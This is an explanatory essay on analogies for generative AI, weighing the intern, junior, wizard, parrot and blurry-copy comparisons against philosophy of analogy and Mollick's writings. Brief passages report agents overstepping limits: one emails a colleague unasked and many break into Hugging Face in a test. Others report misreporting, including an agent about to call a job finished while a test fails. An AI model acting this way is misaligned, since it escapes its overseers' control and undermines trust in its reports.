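# Analogies for what generative AI can do and where it is heading

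## How an analogy makes a claim about AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Most of it is built on large language models (LLMs), programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings, called parameters, to improve these predictions, and further training steers the model towards answering questions and following instructions. The parameters normally stay fixed after release, so if a chatbot recalls what a user told it last week, it is usually because the surrounding software saved a note and added it to the model's input.

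An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. When asked about a faulty program, a chatbot replies with a paragraph of advice, while an agent can open the files, change the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, sometimes for hours, before it reports back.

Few users know how generative AI works inside, and even its developers cannot list in advance everything a new model will be able to do. So people call AI an intern, a student, a parrot, a calculator, an alien mind or the new electricity, and use the same comparisons to predict what it will do next.

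In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of AI comparisons for policymakers, Matthijs Maas first distinguishes metaphors from analogies. A metaphor is an implied comparison between two unlike things that have something in common. An analogy compares two similar but not identical things to help predict or explain something. Maas then uses the words more or less interchangeably, because research in cognitive science suggests that people process both in similar ways. Forecasting gives another reason to treat them alike, because a metaphor becomes an analogy as soon as a speaker bases an expectation on it, and speakers rarely say when they are doing this.

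Some comparisons, such as saying that a model "learns" or "memorizes", are so common among machine-learning researchers that they no longer look like comparisons. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) warn in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that these words have technical definitions that have little to do with how people learn or memorize. An actor memorizes a script deliberately, but a model may reproduce a passage of its training text almost word for word even if nothing in the training singled that passage out.

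### Source and target

Philosophers call the familiar thing in an analogy the source and the thing it describes the target. In "AI is an intern", the intern is the source and the AI system is the target. In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided the source's features into three groups, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the features that source and target are known to share, the negative analogy of those they are known not to share, and the neutral analogy of those not yet placed in either group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of physicists picturing gas molecules as billiard balls. Both have mass, but only the balls have colours. The physicists who used this picture did not yet know whether molecules scatter off one another as balls do.

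Predictions can come only from the neutral part of an analogy, the features that source and target may or may not share, because features known to be shared leave nothing to predict and known differences cannot carry over. Anyone who forecasts by analogy is therefore betting that a feature still in doubt will turn out to be shared.

In the early 1990s, people often called the internet a superhighway. Highways and computer networks both connect many places, carry very mixed traffic and slow down when they are crowded. They also differ, since a lorry that leaves a city is no longer there, while a file that someone sends also stays on the sender's machine. It was still unclear who would pay for the network and who would govern it, and calling it a superhighway was a bet on the answer. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Maas quotes, points out that the phrase implies national funding and federal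 regulation, while "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew by itself and lies beyond regulation. The American government did pay for a main backbone of the internet at the time, but in 1995 it retired that backbone and commercial carriers took over. A forecast of a publicly funded network would therefore have failed, even though the analogy fitted the facts in 1993.

The philosopher John Norton collects several larger failures of this kind from the history of science in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones as a fluid flows from high to low, so physicists concluded that heat, like a fluid, is a substance whose total amount never changes. But by the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work. Water waves need water and sound waves need a material such as air, so physicists supposed that light waves also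 need a medium, which they called the ether. They largely abandoned the idea after Einstein. Galileo correctly inferred from shadows on earth that the moon has mountains, but the analogy with earth failed for the moon's dark depressions, which looked like seas but held no water.

Textbooks warn against "false analogy", but Norton finds the warning nearly useless because readers recognise the false ones only when they already know the answer. An early nineteenth-century physicist had good reason to find the comparison of heat to a fluid strong. An analogy that partly succeeds can also mislead. Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* uses it as an example of an analogy whose untested features turned out not to match once physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron.

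An analogy that fits today's AI systems well therefore gives only weak support to a forecast based on it. Two people can agree on everything that current models do, choose different analogies that fit equally well, and make opposite predictions.

### What an analogy for AI can claim

A person who compares AI with something familiar may be making a claim about level, about distribution or about change.

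A claim about level describes how able the system is now, such as "It writes like a second-year undergraduate." Graders could largely settle that claim by marking a sample of essays.

A claim about distribution concerns which abilities go together. One comparison that Maas lists is the old phrase "idiot savant", for someone brilliant in one narrow field and helpless elsewhere. Testing this comparison requires results on many different tasks, including tasks that look equally hard to a human observer.

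A claim about change concerns how AI's abilities will develop, how fast, and whether they will stop developing. People who describe AI as a trick or as hype expect unforeseen barriers, while people who describe it as humanity's successor expect none that matter. One round of testing can't support such a claim. The evidence must include the same measurement repeated over time and some reason to think that whatever drove the trend will continue.

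An analogy's claims about how well an AI system performs, how broad its abilities are and whether it will improve are independent of one another. A calculator is far above human level at arithmetic, but it can do nothing else and does not improve with use. Comparisons with people make this independence easy to miss because in people the three usually go together. Someone who can prove a theorem can almost always add fractions, and learned to add them first. A listener who hears that a model has reached the level of a university student will therefore tend to assume that it can do whatever students can do and that graduate work comes next. Both assumptions belong to the neutral analogy, the part of a comparison not yet known to hold or fail, and the speaker may have had evidence only about the model's essays.

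### When an argument from analogy is a good one

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the basic form of an argument by analogy. A source and a target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Good and bad arguments both take this form, and Bartha reports that nobody has produced an acceptable rule for telling them apart.

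The strength of an analogy can't be measured by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, because some similarities are irrelevant and some count against the conclusion. Bartha gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple organisms might live on Mars. Present-day Mars is very cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

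Bartha proposes two conditions in place of counting similarities. The first, prior association, requires a clear link in the source between the features it shares with the target and the feature the argument predicts. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think the same link could hold in the target, and in particular no known difference that would break it.

He works through a case from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. To judge the argument, a mathematician identifies the concepts and assumptions used in the proof about rectangles and asks whether any of them is known to lack a counterpart in three dimensions. Other resemblances between rectangles and boxes do not affect the judgment.

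Outside mathematics, the link between the shared properties and the predicted one is usually causal, and Hesse required it to be. Bartha does not, and he supports his view with an example from Benjamin Franklin. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so he thought it might also attract lightning. Franklin knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties to this thirteenth one, only that they occurred together in the laboratory fluid, and he called for an experiment to test the prediction.

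To apply the conditions to AI, suppose someone argues that a model that passes a professional exam can do the professional's job. For human candidates, the two are linked because nobody can memorize every possible question, so correct answers are a sign of an understanding that the candidate will also use at work. A difference between models and people could break this link. Cooper and colleagues describe one possible difference, which is that models can encode details of their training data and reproduce them closely. If the exam questions, or near copies, were in the training data, the score means much less than it would for a person. If they were not, this objection does not apply, although others may. Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on the particular model and exam.

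Norton thinks that this is true of every analogy. In his view, an inference is good because of some specific fact about the two things, not because it fits a general scheme, and investigators have to find that fact case by case. Bartha (2020), replying to him, grants that no universal formal schema for analogical reasoning exists, but they disagree about whether general criteria are still useful. The criteria do seem useful to someone weighing a forecast about AI, as a list of questions to check against the facts, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the forecast is right. The ether analogy met both of Bartha's conditions, given what physicists knew at the time. There was a link, since the waves they understood did travel through a medium, and they knew of no difference that broke it. A forecast that meets the conditions now can fail them a year later because of a new discovery.

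Even a sound analogy supports its conclusion only weakly. Kenny Easwaran, reviewing *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha's 2010 book on the subject, observes that people tend to argue by analogy in fields that they do not yet understand well enough for stronger methods. By "plausible" Bartha means, at the least, that an idea deserves investigation. He also doubts that an analogy can count as evidence in the sense used in probability theory, where evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, given background knowledge *K*, if

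Pr(*H* | *E* and *K*) > Pr(*H* | *K*).

His reason is that the resemblance is already part of *K*, so pointing it out does not change the probability. An analogy can justify giving a hypothesis a non-negligible starting probability, but confirmation has to come from later observations. Hesse disagreed, and held that analogies based on shared observable features could confirm a hypothesis. On either view, a prediction based on an analogy still needs a test like Franklin's experiment.

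Maas writes that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That is fair for a comparison meant to draw attention to one aspect of a technology, but too lenient for one used to make a prediction, because the prediction can be false.

### The range of analogies in use

Maas sorts analogies for AI in expert, policy and public debate into five themes. He counts 55 analogies, but his table has 56 rows.

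| Theme | What the comparisons concern | Some of the entries | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Brain, alien, black box, trick | 13 |
| Operation | How AI works | Evolutionary process, agent, "autocomplete on steroids" | 9 |
| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Tool, animal, slave, mirror to humanity | 10 |
| Function | What people use AI for | Companion, judge, weapon, the new electricity | 15 |
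| Impact | Unintended effects | Pollutant, revolutionary technology | 9 |

Maas says his list is not exhaustive, and he is more interested in law and policy than in forecasting. Analogies can have concrete consequences in law. Artists who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement described the software as a sophisticated collage tool that stores compressed copies of their work. Critics replied that the models hold no such copies, and compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The companies look like infringers if a court accepts the collage comparison, but training may be fair use or fall outside copyright altogether if it accepts the inspector. The choice between the two comparisons should depend on whether the models store copies, which is a question of fact.

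The table has no entry for an intern, apprentice or student. The closest are "labor enhancer" and "labor substitute", which describe AI's effect on jobs, not what kind of worker it resembles. Comparisons to humans are prominent in later collections. Brigitte Nerlich, who tracks metaphors in public talk about science, reviewed papers published mainly in 2025 for Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*. She found that several arrange the comparisons on a scale from tool through system, organism and human to superhuman and mythical. In the title of one, by Oster, McCaleb and Mishra, "Drunk Interns" comes between parrots and overlords.

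## Comparisons with a worker: intern, apprentice, junior, colleague

People had been calling chatbots interns for at least five months when Maas published his list in October 2023. Variants since then include the drunk intern, the well-read junior, the junior developer, the digital employee and the teammate. In the junior-worker analogy, an AI system is like a new hire whose work a more experienced person has to assign and check.

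### Advice on delegating and checking

The best-known text is *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a May 2023 newsletter post by Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. He wanted to correct a mistake he kept seeing, which he had described earlier that year in *Blinded by Analogies*. First-time users pictured a robot or a search engine, asked a chatbot for facts, and were disappointed when it invented some. Mollick thought they should treat AI as people usually treat a new colleague who gets something wrong, by explaining the task again and learning which jobs to hand over.

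Most of the intern post is advice of this kind. Readers should sort their work into four groups. Some tasks they keep to themselves. Dull, unimportant ones they delegate, and then check the results. In a third group, "centaur" tasks, named after the half-human, half-horse creature, person and AI pass the work back and forth. The last group consists of tasks that people hand over without any check, and Mollick expected it to be very small for the time being. (He admitted in the same paragraph that he didn't know Python and simply used whatever Python code the AI gave him.)

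Mollick advised users to try the AI on every part of their job that company rules and privacy allow, to find out which tasks belong where. He guessed that this would take at least five to ten hours. He also advised them to give the AI a role, point out its mistakes and ask it to do better. He said they should treat it differently from a person in one respect, because an AI never gets discouraged. A user can ask for fifty slogans and throw most of them away.

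A footnote calls "intern" a very loose analogy, meant as guidance on working with AI, and adds that nobody should treat human interns like this. Mollick's claim was therefore about how users should behave, and it requires only that AI, like an intern, does useful work that somebody has to check. He acknowledged that the advice was awkward. Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*, on his 2024 book of that name, quotes him as saying that the best way to work with AI is to treat it like a person, which leaves users in an "interesting trap". In a March 2024 passage reproduced on the software engineer Simon Willison's weblog, Mollick calls the analogy imperfect and recommends thinking of AI as an alien person, because that makes it easiest to work with.

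### From advice to a claim about ability

Few people repeated the footnote. Business Insider's *A Wharton professor says AI is like an 'intern'* (2023) kept the advice that AI tools need guidance, but its headline was about an intern who lies a little to please the boss. Six days later, Stride's company blog summarised Mollick's post in *LLMs are the ultimate interns* (2023), which says language models "are essentially gifted interns" with a wealth of knowledge that they don't fully understand how to use. Mollick's post was about how to use the models, but Stride's summary describes what they can do.

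Writers then began adding adjectives to "intern". Punya Mishra (2023), in *ChatGPT is a smart, drunk intern*, drew on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, which is about people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. A sober beginner makes mistakes because he is still learning, but a drunk intern may know the answer and still give a different one, and his supervisor can't predict when he will. Nerlich (2024), in *Hunting for AI metaphors*, attributed the phrase to disgruntled users and listed it alongside the friendlier "partner", "buddy" and "tutor". *My Perfunctory Intern* (2025), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, cites a fellow blogger's earlier description of ChatGPT as a fast and tireless novice intern, but reports that the paid version was "not so tireless" when used to write Python code.

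People added these adjectives where "intern" alone did not fit. Interns are not typically brilliant or drunk, and they do not usually tire of a task sooner than other staff. The word "intern" still conveys low rank and a need for supervision.

In *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, Justin Skycak compares an LLM to a junior who has read everything and has impressive skills but lacks the context that people acquire through years of work in a field. Such a junior can help gather ideas at the start of a project and, at the end, build something that others have specified completely. In between, somebody has to work out what the problem really is and turn an idea into a specification. Skycak thinks that at a senior enough level this middle part is 99% of the work, and that much of the knowledge it requires is not public. Without guidance, the junior may also believe that the project went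 well when the result works but is unusable because it doesn't solve the problem.

Skycak expects the reply "wait a couple of years" and answers that it underestimates the gap. He also says that AI coding tools fail on anything outside standard logic, but his post has no date and that complaint is now out of date. Mollick reports in *The twilight of the chatbots* (June 2026) that the research organisation Epoch found that one model, working alone for 14 hours, built a software package that would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. This is strong evidence that AI can build software, but it doesn't settle whether a model can decide what a particular company ought to build, which was Skycak's main point.

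Programmers readily took up the comparison, calling a coding assistant, a program that writes or changes code on request, a junior developer. In many software firms an experienced programmer reads a junior's code before it goes into the product, so the comparison suggested checking the assistant's code in the same way. Few other professions review all of their juniors' work so systematically.

### Colleague, digital employee, teammate

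One reader who commented on Mollick's 2023 post preferred "teammate", arguing that people dismiss an intern's ideas more easily. By November 2024 Mollick also wanted to drop the intern analogy. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he says that it leads people to use AI in very constrained ways, and that any recent leading model is probably much better than an intern "but also weirder". He proposed instead a new coworker with infinite patience and glowing references who forgets everything at the end of each conversation. A year later he was describing a digital coworker. Willison (2025) quotes his assessment that Google's Gemini 3 still needs a manager to guide and check it, but that the manager's job is changing from fixing its mistakes to directing its work.

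Companies also began comparing AI to an employee. Eric Dodds's timeline of AI metaphors, *AI transcends the metaphor* (2026), dates the "digital employee" to 2025 and describes it as a return to human comparisons with more at stake. Dodds quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might that year "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies". Dodds, who works for an AI company himself, says the digital employee was still the dominant story in May 2026. The older word "intern" also remains in use, and OpenAI called one of its research goals an automated "research intern".

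Calling AI an "employee" suggests more than calling it an "intern", because employees hold a position, follow company rules and answer to a boss for what they do. The word also lets sellers compare the price of the software with a salary. Experiments could test whether people check the work of an "AI employee" less carefully than that of an AI tool.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think managers can apply much of what they know about human teams to AI agents. But in *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) note that an organisation can instantly put as many AI workers to work as it needs, and that the hard part is giving each of them something useful to do. They also warn that agents may not follow instructions faithfully, and may spend time and money on tasks that older, simpler software did just as well.

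### Wizards, managers and patrons

Mollick had in the meantime moved away from the worker analogy. In September 2025, as he recounts in *On Working with Wizards*, he gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the paper that had launched his academic career and told it to criticise the methods, find better ones and apply them. He had spent more than a year on the paper, and many experts had read it before a major journal published it. After nine minutes and forty seconds the model returned a detailed critique. It had found a small error, involving linked numbers in two tables, that nobody had noticed before. Mollick confirmed the error, but he could not find out how the model had spotted it or whether it had done everything else it reported.

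He compared this to working with a wizard. The user asks, waits, and receives something impressive without seeing how it was made. Mollick still judged the quality by human standards, and would have expected such work from a graduate student after a couple of hours or more. But the user could no longer ask for an explanation of each step, as a supervisor can with an intern, and could only inspect the result. Mollick thought errors would become harder to spot as the results improved. He advised "provisional trust", which means asking whether a result is good enough for its purpose. One reader objected that the software's designers choose whether to hide the steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, displays its steps, and this reader often interrupts it when it is about to report a job as finished even though a test still fails.

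In January 2026 the image was management. Mollick had taught a class at the University of Pennsylvania, mostly of executive MBA students, in which people who had seldom written code tried to create a start-up in four days with the help of AI agents. Mollick, in *Management as AI superpower*, judged that they got roughly ten times further than his earlier students had in a whole semester. He credits their experience in defining a task and recognising good work. He also gives a rule for when to delegate, which makes no mention of interns. Let *H* be the time the task would take the person, *A* the time needed to request, wait for and check the AI's version, and *p* the probability that this version is good enough. Somebody who tries the AI once, and does the work alone if it fails, spends on average

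*A* + (1 − *p*)*H*,

which is less than *H* whenever *pH* is greater than *A*. Mollick takes his numbers from GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, checking took about an hour, and the best models then available matched or beat the professionals 72% of the time. He puts the average saving at three hours. Since 0.72 × 7 is about five hours, his figure allows about two hours for prompting, waiting and checking.

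This is the 2023 advice without the comparison to an intern, and the user can estimate each quantity for a particular task. However, the rule assumes that the person checking always recognises a bad result, so it leaves out the effects of errors they miss.

In June 2026 Mollick changed his analogy again. He had early access to Claude Fable, a new model from Anthropic, and asked it for a map showing how far a traveller can get from various cities in a given time. By Mollick's account in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, the model started other AI agents to do research, collected data on more than 2,200 flights as well as rail timetables and road speeds, then wrote and tested the code. It made hundreds of small choices without consulting him. He now compared himself to a patron who commissions work from a studio, pays for it and judges the result. Later that month, however, he again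 advised readers to think of themselves as managers. A study by OpenAI and academic economists had found that a quarter of OpenAI's staff ran at least four agents at once every week, though few workplaces resemble OpenAI's.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2026), in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, reads this sequence as a gradual disenchantment, in which each generation of models leaves Mollick with less to do. This reading is only partly fair, because Mollick's praise for the results grew along with his unease. *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* describes the present as work with an AI that is sometimes, but not always, better than its user. The sequence records Mollick's own experiments, mostly in fields he knows well, so it is better evidence of how quickly an attentive user can outgrow an analogy than of how AI performs in an ordinary office.

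### The apprentice and the sorcerer's apprentice

People sometimes use "apprentice" as another word for intern, but comparing AI to an intern mainly describes its level of ability, while comparing it to an apprentice describes a course of development with a known end. An intern may stay for a summer. An apprentice spends years learning a trade by watching and copying a master, and both expect the apprentice to equal the master in the end.

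The apprentice comparison partly fits, since language models learn from the recorded work of skilled people and imitation is a large part of their training. But a released model normally doesn't improve by watching the particular lawyer or engineer who uses it. It also learned mostly from the written record, while an apprentice picks up things that nobody in the workshop ever wrote down. Skycak's junior lacks the same kind of context.

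It is also doubtful that AI will end up matching a human master, as an apprentice is expected to. A learner who only copies has no obvious way to surpass the master, but developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. Mollick points out that nobody selects the steps such agents take. So there is no particular reason for their ability to stop at a human master's level, or to reach that level in every part of the trade.

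Mollick is more worried about the human apprentices. Every time people hand a task to a wizard, they lose a chance to develop the judgement they need to check the wizard's work. He asks how teachers can train people to verify work in a field they have not mastered.

The sorcerer's apprentice comes from a poem that Goethe wrote in 1797. Left alone in the house, the apprentice uses a spell to make a broom fetch water. The house begins to flood, and he has forgotten the word that stops the broom. He splits it with an axe, but then both halves fetch water. The sorcerer returns and stops them with one command. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used the story around 1960 to warn about automatic machines that people start and cannot interrupt in time.

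Nerlich lists the sorcerer's apprentice among the comparisons that present AI as a nefarious or capricious agent, along with the genie who grants a wish literally and unhelpfully. But in the poem the apprentice is the person, and the AI system corresponds to the broom. This changes the prediction, because an ordinary apprentice becomes less of a worry as he improves, whereas the broom carries water perfectly well from the start and a stronger one would only flood the house sooner. Preventing the flood depends on whether the person can stop the broom and whether the instruction said when to stop.

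In *Agency and Agents*, Mollick describes asking two agents for help with a task, and one of them emailed a colleague of his without being asked. He blames himself, because he had earlier given the agent permission to send email. He also describes a July 2026 security test at OpenAI in which hundreds of agents cooperated to break into the website Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped its tests only after an alarm about a separate intrusion into its own computers. As a remedy, Mollick proposes what he calls a Twilight Factory, in which agents do most of the work but turn to people at set points for approval, for expertise, for ideas unlike their own, and for decisions interesting enough that a person would want to make them.

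### The seven assumptions

Someone who calls AI an intern may mean only that users should check its work, but the comparison usually creates other expectations. Seven of them matter for judging what AI can do now or predicting what it will do next.

| Assumption | What the comparison takes for granted | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The AI has a beginner's ability. | AI systems match experienced workers on a fair sample of a job's tasks, or fail at most of what a beginner can do. |
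| Evenness | Its skills rise together. | The same system does expert work on one task and fails at another that people in the job find easier. |
| Familiar errors | It makes the mistakes that a supervisor would expect. | Experienced supervisors miss errors in AI work that they would catch in a junior's, or find errors that no junior makes. |
| Learning on the job | It improves through experience and feedback. | Users have to make the same corrections month after month until the developer releases a new model. |
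| Promotion | Seniority follows with time. | Its abilities stop growing, or grow without passing through the grades of a human career in order. |
| One worker | It works at human speed and in human numbers. | One person can run many copies at once, or receive a day's work within minutes. |
| Accountability | It answers for its work and keeps to instructions. | It takes steps that nobody authorised or misreports what it did, and only people bear the consequences. |

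The one-worker assumption contradicts Mollick's 2023 post, in which the interns worked "infinitely fast" and billions of people got one on the same day. It therefore belongs to the negative analogy, the ways in which AI is known to differ from an intern. The other assumptions were open questions then, and several still are.

Of these, Mollick himself most often doubts evenness. He writes of the "jagged frontier" of AI, which is very good at some tasks and worse at others in ways that are hard to predict without experience of it. If this jaggedness, as researchers call it, is strong, "a beginner's ability" has no clear meaning, because the level measured depends on which tasks the tester picks.

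Human juniors become senior largely because they learn on the job. AI systems mostly improve when a developer trains and releases a new model, which may be much better but has not learned from its predecessor's months of work. The forecast that today's AI intern will be tomorrow's manager may still come true, but the experience of human interns gives it little support, because the main cause of their promotion is missing or much weaker in AI. The forecast meets Bartha's first condition, prior association, because learning and promotion are linked in human workers, but it has trouble meeting his second, potential for generalization.

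The entrepreneur Alex Lieberman's advice in *Treat AI Like Your Genius Intern* (2026) depends on the same point. He tells executives to start their AI on a short leash, with one low-stakes job, and to give feedback until it has met their standard and earned some trust. This is sensible with a person, who will be the same person next month. But the next update may replace the AI with another model, and the executive then has to decide how much trust to carry over.

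### Objections and replies

In 2024 Mollick complained that the intern analogy makes people use AI in constrained ways. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen had made the fullest version of this argument two months earlier. His article *4 Metaphors for Working with AI* (Nielsen, 2024) calls the intern an excellent metaphor for early 2023 that had since led people to expect too little of AI. A manager who pictures an intern won't think to ask for an analysis of a million customer support tickets, although AI can do it and no person could read more than a few hundred of them. Supervisors also don't usually ask interns to teach them. Nielsen proposes that users also think of AI as a coworker, a teacher and a coach. The coach is the most interesting of these, because a coach doesn't have to be better than the person being coached, just as an ageing gymnastics coach can spot a bent knee in a jump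 they can no longer do.

Defenders of the intern analogy can point out that Mollick told readers to expect rapid improvement, in a section of his post headed "The worst AI intern you will ever have". Nielsen himself keeps the analogy for some jobs, and predicted that AI's analysis of usability studies would stay at intern level until 2027. Skycak would say that the ceiling implied by the analogy is real in senior work, where it matters. Replacing "intern" with "coworker" raises the assumed level of ability but still implies that AI is equally able at every task. Nielsen partly avoids this problem by telling users to choose the role according to the task. But to choose correctly, users must know how well AI does that task, which is what they hoped to learn from the metaphor.

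A second complaint is about checking. Users who think of AI as an intern may check its work too much. Nielsen notes that if a few hundred out of millions of social media posts are misclassified, the overall result hardly changes, so rereading each one would waste the time the AI had saved. Other users check too little, or check the wrong things. An intern's supervisor has normally done the intern's job and knows where beginners make mistakes, but many people use AI for work they cannot do themselves, as Mollick did with Python, so they cannot supervise it. Calling AI a "colleague" may well make this worse, since people seldom check a colleague's work line by line.

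The best reply is that the intern comparison was never meant to determine how much checking is needed. Mollick's 2026 rule bases that on the task, and he expects experts to do better because they write clearer instructions and evaluate the results faster. The reader who watches Claude Code at work adds that checking is easier when the software shows its steps. Both replies are sound for people who know the field. Others would need to find somebody who does, and a firm should also have such a person before it hires an intern.

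Another objection is that the comparison insults interns. Hackaday's *ChatGPT, The Worst Summer Intern Ever* opens with memories of two very smart summer interns its author hired in the pharmaceutical industry. Firms take on interns partly to train them and to find future staff, and a comparison that reduces them to cheap, error-prone labour leaves that purpose out. Nielsen treats the objection as a joke, making "It is demeaning to interns" one of the wrong answers in the quiz at the end of his article. Mollick's footnote is a better reply because it limits the comparison to AI and rules out treating human interns the same way. An employer could still reverse the comparison and conclude that an AI subscription can replace a junior. Workplace evidence would be needed to show whether employers do this, but the reasoning would be poor even if the AI did the tasks just as well, because the firm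 would also lose its supply of experienced staff.

Some critics would drop the comparison with a worker altogether. Dodds describes a reaction in 2026 against giving AI a personality, and gives the example of comparing it to an exoskeleton, a powered frame that makes its wearer stronger. An article by the company Kasava made the comparison popular, though Dodds finds the article a little self-serving because it also promotes Kasava's product. Unlike a worker, an exoskeleton does not learn a trade, expect promotion or communicate with colleagues, and its wearer remains responsible for what it lifts.

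## Comparisons with tools, imitators, alien minds and earlier technologies

The exoskeleton is one of many comparisons that do not liken AI to a worker. Critics call generative AI an imitator, practical users call it a tool, some researchers call it an alien mind, and many social scientists see it as the latest in a long line of technologies. None of these comparisons relies on the seven assumptions behind the junior-worker analogy, but each suggests its own forecast.

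### Imitators: the parrot and the blurry copy

The linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined the best-known phrase of this kind, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) describes a language model as a system that strings together pieces of its training text by how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

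"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" starts from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Training text contains only the forms. People in conversation also intend to communicate something, and they keep a rough picture of what the other person knows and believes. Readers build such a picture out of habit even when no person wrote the text, so a chatbot's answer can seem meaningful because the reader has supplied the meaning. The paper warns of the risks when people act on such text and nobody is accountable for it. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them".

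A year earlier, Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had illustrated the argument with an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in until it can predict their replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It copes with small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

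In this story, a lack of meaning leads to a lack of ability. That may be why many people take "stochastic parrot" as a forecast that a system which only recombines its training text must soon stop improving. The 2021 paper doesn't draw this conclusion. It describes models that had already beaten one test of understanding after another, and asks whether such results bring anyone closer to a machine that understands. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin thinks the phrase has lost its original scope. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) calls it a "folk theory", an informal explanation that treats one real feature of the systems as an account of everything they are or could become. By March 2026, according to Making Science Public's *Metaphors in AI and genomics going beyond blueprints and parrots* (2026), the phrase had become shorthand for the criticism that language models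 lack understanding and that their scale brings risks.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) makes a related comparison in his *New Yorker* article *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. He begins with a German construction company whose photocopier changed the numbers on a floor plan. The plan had three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored a single image for patches that looked alike. This is lossy compression, which permanently discards some information, as the JPEG format does with photographs. The errors were hard to notice because the copy was sharp rather than blurry.

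Chiang argues that a language model likewise keeps only the statistical regularities of the web and reconstructs something plausible from them. Its invented facts correspond to the wrong room sizes. He takes seriously the idea that good compression requires understanding, since the most compact way to store a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and keep a calculator program. But GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, got only about 10% of five-digit sums right and did not seem to carry the one. He concludes that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

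Chiang also said when people should give up his metaphor. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, so the comparison would no longer apply if a model ever wrote text good enough to train new models, which he thought would probably take a major breakthrough. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on answers from its large model R1. Developers usually select such text first, for example by keeping only the solutions that reach the right answer. Chiang's comparison holds up better without selection. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that successive models trained on one another's unfiltered output lose the rarer parts of the original data and end up producing nonsense.

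### Does imitation set a limit on ability?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a numerical reason to doubt it in Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, a blog post from 2023. Developers score a model's predictions by its loss,

*L* = −mean(ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A typical value of *p* is therefore e^(−*L*). The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters had a loss of 1.97, which corresponds to a probability of 14%. The version with 175 billion had a loss of 1.73, or 17.7%. As an imitator the larger model was only slightly better, yet it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, against 9.2% for the smaller one. The arithmetic failure that Chiang described was real, but its position depended on the size of the model.

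Barak's other example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It began by learning to predict human moves, then surpassed human players by playing against itself. A later version used no human games. Lin cautions that search and self-improvement work best when a program can score each attempt, and less well where people dispute what counts as a good result.

Mathematics meets that condition, and it has produced the sharpest test of the idea that imitators must stall. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark uses unpublished problems from professional mathematicians, and its hardest part is Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved,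 and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected version with 43 problems, and the revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early score, but they can't account for the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them, the best model would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones. Memorization is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, though Epoch holds some back.

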